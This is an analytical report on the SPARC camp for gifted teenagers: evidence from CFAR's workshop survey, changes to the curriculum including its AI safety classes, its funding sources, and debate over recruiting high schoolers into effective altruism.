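Chen lists aversions among the things SPARC taught him to think about, but he doesn't say whether he started exercising. He finds it hard to tell what changed, because he can barely remember living without SPARC's ideas. His estimate of a quarter is best read as a sign that he found the camp very useful. He believes that many students who attended both SPARC and the US olympiad team's training camp learned more from SPARC, but this is his impression of other people's views.

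### CFAR's study of its adult workshops

CFAR tried to measure the effects of its teaching on adults. Keys surveyed people about a week before a four-day workshop and again about a year later. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people completed the first survey, and 135 (69%) answered the second. They were between 18 and 43 years old, with an average age of 27. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them out for a year.

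The table shows some of the results. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by how much people varied before the workshop (their standard deviation). An effect of 0.3 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
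| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or school | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Confidence in solving problems | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
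| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

In the online discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a contributor points out that effects between 0.2 and 0.5 are commonly classed as small, but thought the change in conscientiousness notable for a four-day workshop. Chance is unlikely to explain the results as a whole, since 13 of the 24 measures in Keys' summary improved significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change.

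Biased answers are a bigger concern. Keys trusts the two largest effects less because the workshop teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful. Participants may have learned which answer sounds better without changing what they do. People who gained nothing may also have been less willing to fill out another survey. If none of the people who didn't respond had changed, the largest effect would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Keys thinks this is too pessimistic. For the last two workshops, CFAR followed up with participants until 88% had responded, and the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

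The participants might also have improved without CFAR. Keys' best argument against this is that the gap between surveys ranged from about six months to a year and a half, and people with longer gaps hadn't improved more. This makes steady personal growth a poor explanation, but the results would look much the same if people tended to sign up when their lives felt stuck and most felt better within six months anyway. Keys asked five CFAR staff members whether people usually arrived at a high or low point in their lives. On average they leaned very slightly toward a high point, but all five said they were unsure.

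Two of the smaller effects have better evidence. In a small trial in 2012, CFAR decided at random whether some applicants could attend, and found gains in emotional stability and in confidence about solving problems. Keys warns that the trial measured many outcomes in few people, which makes false positives more likely.

The study provides very little evidence on whether people became less biased. Keys tested for four kinds of reasoning error, giving each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterward so that nobody would see it twice. For three of the errors, the groups were too small to show any bias in the first place. The fourth test was a logic puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is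 looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of those tested before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those tested afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The results on conversations are more relevant to Zhang's view that culture matters most. The share of people who remembered discussing one of their own biases in the past week rose from 56% to 64%, which was not quite statistically significant. They were no more likely than before to recall a friend suggesting something they could improve. If SPARC works because students correct each other, its benefits may fade once they return to friends who don't do this.

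In an online comment, a CFAR staff member named Dan, evidently Keys, called such standard psychological measures mainly a "sanity check" on whether the workshop was doing something. They are an even rougher guide to SPARC, which lasts longer, teaches much more mathematics and takes students who are mostly younger than anyone in the study. A similar survey of SPARC students would also be harder to interpret, because many teenagers leave home for college within a year or two of the camp. Without a control group, researchers could wrongly attribute to SPARC the kind of skills that Chen says he picked up in a dormitory.

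## How the curriculum changed from 2012 to 2026

SPARC's first curriculum came from the founders' list of things they wished they had known in high school. One organizer later admitted that in 2012 they hadn't really known what they were doing and mainly wanted to get the camp started.

For later years, a class title with a teacher's name is good evidence that SPARC taught the subject. Mission statements and grant proposals are weaker evidence, because the organizers wrote them for particular readers and could reword them without changing any classes.

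### The first objectives

Before the 2013 camp, Critch expected to revise the curriculum "quite a bit" but keep three objectives from 2012, because the students had seemed to like them. One was for students to learn mathematical tools for large decisions, among which he included basic machine learning methods and ways to judge policies and charities. Another was for them to notice common biases in their own and other people's decisions, such as when choosing a career. The third was for them to practice productivity and people skills, such as managing work habits and feeling comfortable with strangers, so that they could join teams working on important problems.

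Machine learning was therefore part of the plan three years before the AI classes SPARC is better known for. Choosing a career and comparing charities are also central topics in effective altruism, although Critch didn't use the term.

The organizer who later named statistics, programming and life skills as the camp's themes was looking for a common thread in existing courses. Unlike those themes, Critch's objectives included biases but not programming. SPARC kept teaching about biases, though, so the two organizers were probably sorting much the same classes in different ways. Neither of them mentioned AI risk, nor does Chen in his list of what he learned at the camp between 2013 and 2015. He listed only what stayed with him, so the omission doesn't rule out a class on the subject.

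### Classes on AI and effective altruism

AI became more prominent in 2015, when SPARC applied for money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the proposal, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), SPARC promised a camp that emphasized AI, overcoming biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would focus on AI's effects on society.

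Christiano argued in his slides that SPARC can identify high school students who have a significant chance of becoming top researchers, and that more thoughtful researchers will make technology more beneficial. The argument also assumes that the camp makes its students more thoughtful, which is the hardest part to show. According to the slides, explicit discussion of AI's impacts and ethics was new "this year", probably 2016.

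According to Davey, SPARC held more than ten classes in 2016 and 2017 on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", named after Google's free software for building machine learning models. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught "Optimization", and Michael Webb taught "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization".

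Judging by their titles, three of these six classes were technical and three were about the future or doing good. Ten classes in two years is five a year, which would have filled about a sixth of the 30 hours of class in Christiano's slides if each lasted an hour. The share could be higher if some classes ran for several sessions, or lower for a student who skipped some of the classes that SPARC made optional in 2017.

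Davey's interview appeared on FLI's website, in a series about projects FLI had funded, so both FLI and SPARC had a reason to emphasize AI. The titles and teachers are specific enough to trust, but they are those of a broad camp with a substantial AI component rather than an AI camp.

### From 2018 to 2026

Chen warned in 2018 that SPARC had changed direction since 2015, but he didn't explain how. The new AI classes may be part of what he meant.

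For the next few years, there is little evidence except the camp's descriptions of itself. SPARC (2021) described a program in which students develop quantitative skills and apply them "to themselves and the world". The homepage for the 2024 camp mentions only "the world". This is probably a shortened sentence rather than a move away from classes on habits and emotions, because the same homepage promises "personal growth" and periods of self-reflection.

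The 2024 homepage also mentions university-level concepts "from causal modeling to cognitive science". That phrase gives a range rather than a list of classes, so SPARC may have taught AI that year even though the homepage doesn't mention it.

The organizers were more specific in their 2026 appeal on Manifund. They emphasized estimation, causal inference, agency and "AI literacy", which they described as "more safety oriented". A former Jane Street trader teaches a class on markets. The teachers of the AI safety classes have worked at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. In 2016 and 2017, two of the camp's founders taught most of the AI-related classes that Davey names.

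The 2026 list also includes statistics and two branches of pure mathematics, type theory and topology. Type theory is a kind of logic in which every expression has a type, such as "whole number", and it is the basis of many computer programs that check proofs. Topology studies the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. A coffee mug and a doughnut are the same in topology because each has one hole. These classes don't fit well with Zhang's view that more mathematics is rarely what olympiad winners need most. However, high school contests cover little of either subject, so even a very strong student could find them new.

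It's harder to tell what happened to the life skills classes. The appeal doesn't mention posture, aversion factoring or comfort zones, but it was a request for donations to fund student projects, so it didn't need to list every class. Early in 2026, SPARC's *Student life* page still listed noticing, cognitive biases and improv, but only as examples of classes and activities the camp had held "in the past". Borderless lists several of the same examples for the 2026 camp, probably because it copied them from SPARC.

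The growth of AI classes after 2015 and the arrival of specialist teachers are well documented, but whether life skills classes declined is a guess.

### Funding and independence

The table shows the main grants with a publicly stated purpose. The purpose in the first row comes from SPARC's proposal, and the others come from Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
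| 2015 | FLI | About $30,000 a year in 2016 and 2017, as part of a three-year grant | Thoughtful, safety-conscious AI researchers |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 over two years | Wider horizons for students, and more awareness of effective altruism and AI risk |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 over two years | Wider horizons, and more awareness of effective altruism |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $700,000 over two years | Projects and ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism |
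| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $180,000 | Operating support |

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* states the aim of the 2022 grant, and Timelines Wiki gives the date of the 2018 grant.

Open Philanthropy's four grants total about $1.74 million. They grew from $152,000 a year to $350,000, although the camp had cost only about $90,000 in 2015. Some of the 2016 money was for expenses outside the camp, including events for former students and half of a logistics manager's salary. The 2022 grant was more than twice what the organizers now say SPARC costs each year, so it may also have paid for other activities.

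The last grant was an "exit grant", meant to support an organization as its funder withdraws. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024) dates it to August 2024 and gives no reason for the withdrawal.

SPARC became independent of CFAR at almost the same time. The new nonprofit incorporated in July 2024, according to Siviq's *Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition Inc*, which reproduces data from the nonprofit's first tax return. The return covers the period from July 25, the fifth day of that summer's camp. It reports income of exactly $180,000 and no expenses, so another organization, presumably CFAR, must have paid for the 2024 camp. Zhang is president, and none of the three officers received a salary. The return gives the nonprofit's purpose as teaching talented young people about "applying quantitative skills to the world".

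SPARC now relies on different donors. In the Manifund appeal, the organizers report $120,000 from "quant sponsors", presumably firms that trade using mathematical models, and say they don't want these to be the only sponsors. Such firms compete to hire people who are good at mathematics. SPARC also has a markets class taught by a former trader, a staff member from the trading firm Hudson River Trading and guests from Citadel. The traders could easily have come through friendships with the staff, so this doesn't show that sponsors shaped the curriculum. But anyone who worries about the influence of Open Philanthropy's money should ask the same questions about the quant sponsors' money.

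### Education or recruitment

From the start, some of SPARC's supporters saw it as a way to interest gifted students in their own causes. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed running SPARC, at a cost of roughly $30,000, among ways to reduce AI risk. It wanted to reach young mathematicians and programmers because it thought they were more open to radical ideas, less settled in their careers and better at inventing new mathematics.

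In 2016, Open Philanthropy thought that a stronger SPARC could draw some of the country's best young mathematicians toward effective altruism, and so toward causes it was likely to fund itself. In a separate call for proposals, it sought programs for people aged 15 to 25 that covered effective altruism, rationality, longtermism or global catastrophic risks. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a group of students who followed the path such funders had in mind, from high school camps close to effective altruism to effective altruism clubs in college.

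Zhang told Davey in an interview that SPARC exposes students to good ideas without pushing them to become effective altruists. Davey adds that the instructors don't push students toward AI either. Zhang described the official aim as producing future leaders in their communities, "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law", who could become allies across fields.

A former student has written that people around CFAR started SPARC to get mathematics students interested in effective altruism and in making AI safe, and that its focus has since widened. This may be right about some founders' motives, but the claim that the focus widened doesn't match the record of classes very well. The 2013 objectives were already broad, and discussion of AI became more explicit a few years later. Many of the founders cared about AI risk and also wanted to teach the things they had missed at school, so both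 may have been reasons for starting the camp.

The best published case against this kind of outreach is in the comments on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (Buck, 2020), a post that mostly favors it. One critic, Neel Nanda, had attended ESPR at 17 and thought it had greatly increased the good he would do in his life. He still found outreach to high school students more ethically questionable than outreach to university students, because teenagers are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. He also knew people who had bad experiences at the camp, more often with its rationality side than with effective altruism.

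Another commenter replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so one might as well carefully share good ones. Nanda answered that most teenagers are never influenced so strongly and deliberately by any set of ideas. A third commenter, Linch, thought effective altruism was also more "totalizing" than most alternatives, meaning it tends to take over more of a person's life. These are good answers to the claim that all influence is alike. Spending ten days with brilliant adults who have organized their careers around an idea is quite different from picking up a vague respect for money from one's hometown.

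Peter Hurford commented that good students often want authority figures to like them, so they may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. This raises a problem for Zhang's distinction between exposing and pushing, because an instructor could avoid all pressure and still get agreement that doesn't last.

The strongest reply is that keeping quiet would not help such students much. Many already read about AI and effective altruism online, and they may think about these subjects more carefully in a class of seven than alone. Benjamin Todd, another commenter, tries to give people information that helps them make better decisions "by their own lights" rather than adopt a marketing mindset. Buck argues that people who hear about the ideas early have longer to practice using them. But he worries that young people might give up intellectual hobbies, such as doing mathematics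 for fun, to concentrate on AI safety.

SPARC's breadth makes Zhang's claim more believable, because a camp with classes on topology and negotiation gives students other things to admire. The claim would be more believable still if students regularly heard objections to effective altruism from instructors they respected just as much. The camp could also tell applicants what its funders hope for. Open Philanthropy published its aims, but SPARC's 2024 homepage did not mention them. At ESPR in 2017, a staff member hoped the camp would produce people motivated to work on rationality and effective altruism. Colleagues objected, and the staff member later agreed with much of what they had said.

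### What funders knew about results

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that SPARC's effects were hard to assess, because the camp was young and its students were still in high school. It relied instead on its good opinion of several instructors, conversations with people who knew the camp, and the students' records before they arrived. Those records show that SPARC was good at attracting talented students, but not that it improved them.

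The funder also listed five follow-up questions. Four were about the new logistics manager, including how much time that person saved the founders and what the camp could now accomplish, and the fifth was about corporate fundraising. None was about what students had learned. This makes some sense for a grant meant largely to free the founders from paperwork, but it made the follow-up unlikely to show whether the classes worked. In 2022, ten years after the first camp, Open Philanthropy still wrote only that SPARC "could encourage" students to pursue effective altruism and longtermism.

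Others who wanted better evidence had trouble finding it. Buck knew "a decent number" of former SPARC and ESPR students who worked on what effective altruists consider the most important problems, but he said it is always hard to tell what caused this. Ryan Carey couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the rest of Europe who had attended these programs and now worked full time on effective altruism. He suggested that fewer than 1% of students had gone on to do so, and asked for American data. Todd, who was more skeptical than Buck about teaching high school students, said data from SPARC could change his mind, but he hadn't seen any.

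A commenter who had looked at similar programs was excited about the careers of about one participant in three. SPARC's first eight camps had about 240 places, so the low estimate would mean no more than two people and the high one about 80. Much of the gap exists because the low estimate counted full-time jobs in one movement, while the high one counted promising careers, which are far more common. The second commenter also admitted to having had an incentive to be optimistic. Neither estimate shows how many of these people would have made the same choices without a camp.

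Open Philanthropy later collected better data on what leads people into longtermist work, though not on SPARC in particular. Rose ran its 2020 survey of 217 people, most of them already involved or interested in such work. They had first heard about effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them. This is some support for reaching people in high school, but Open Philanthropy had mainly invited people it expected to do a lot of good, and Rose warns that the survey consists mostly of success stories. A student who went to a camp at 16, disliked the ideas and never came back to them would probably not have been invited.
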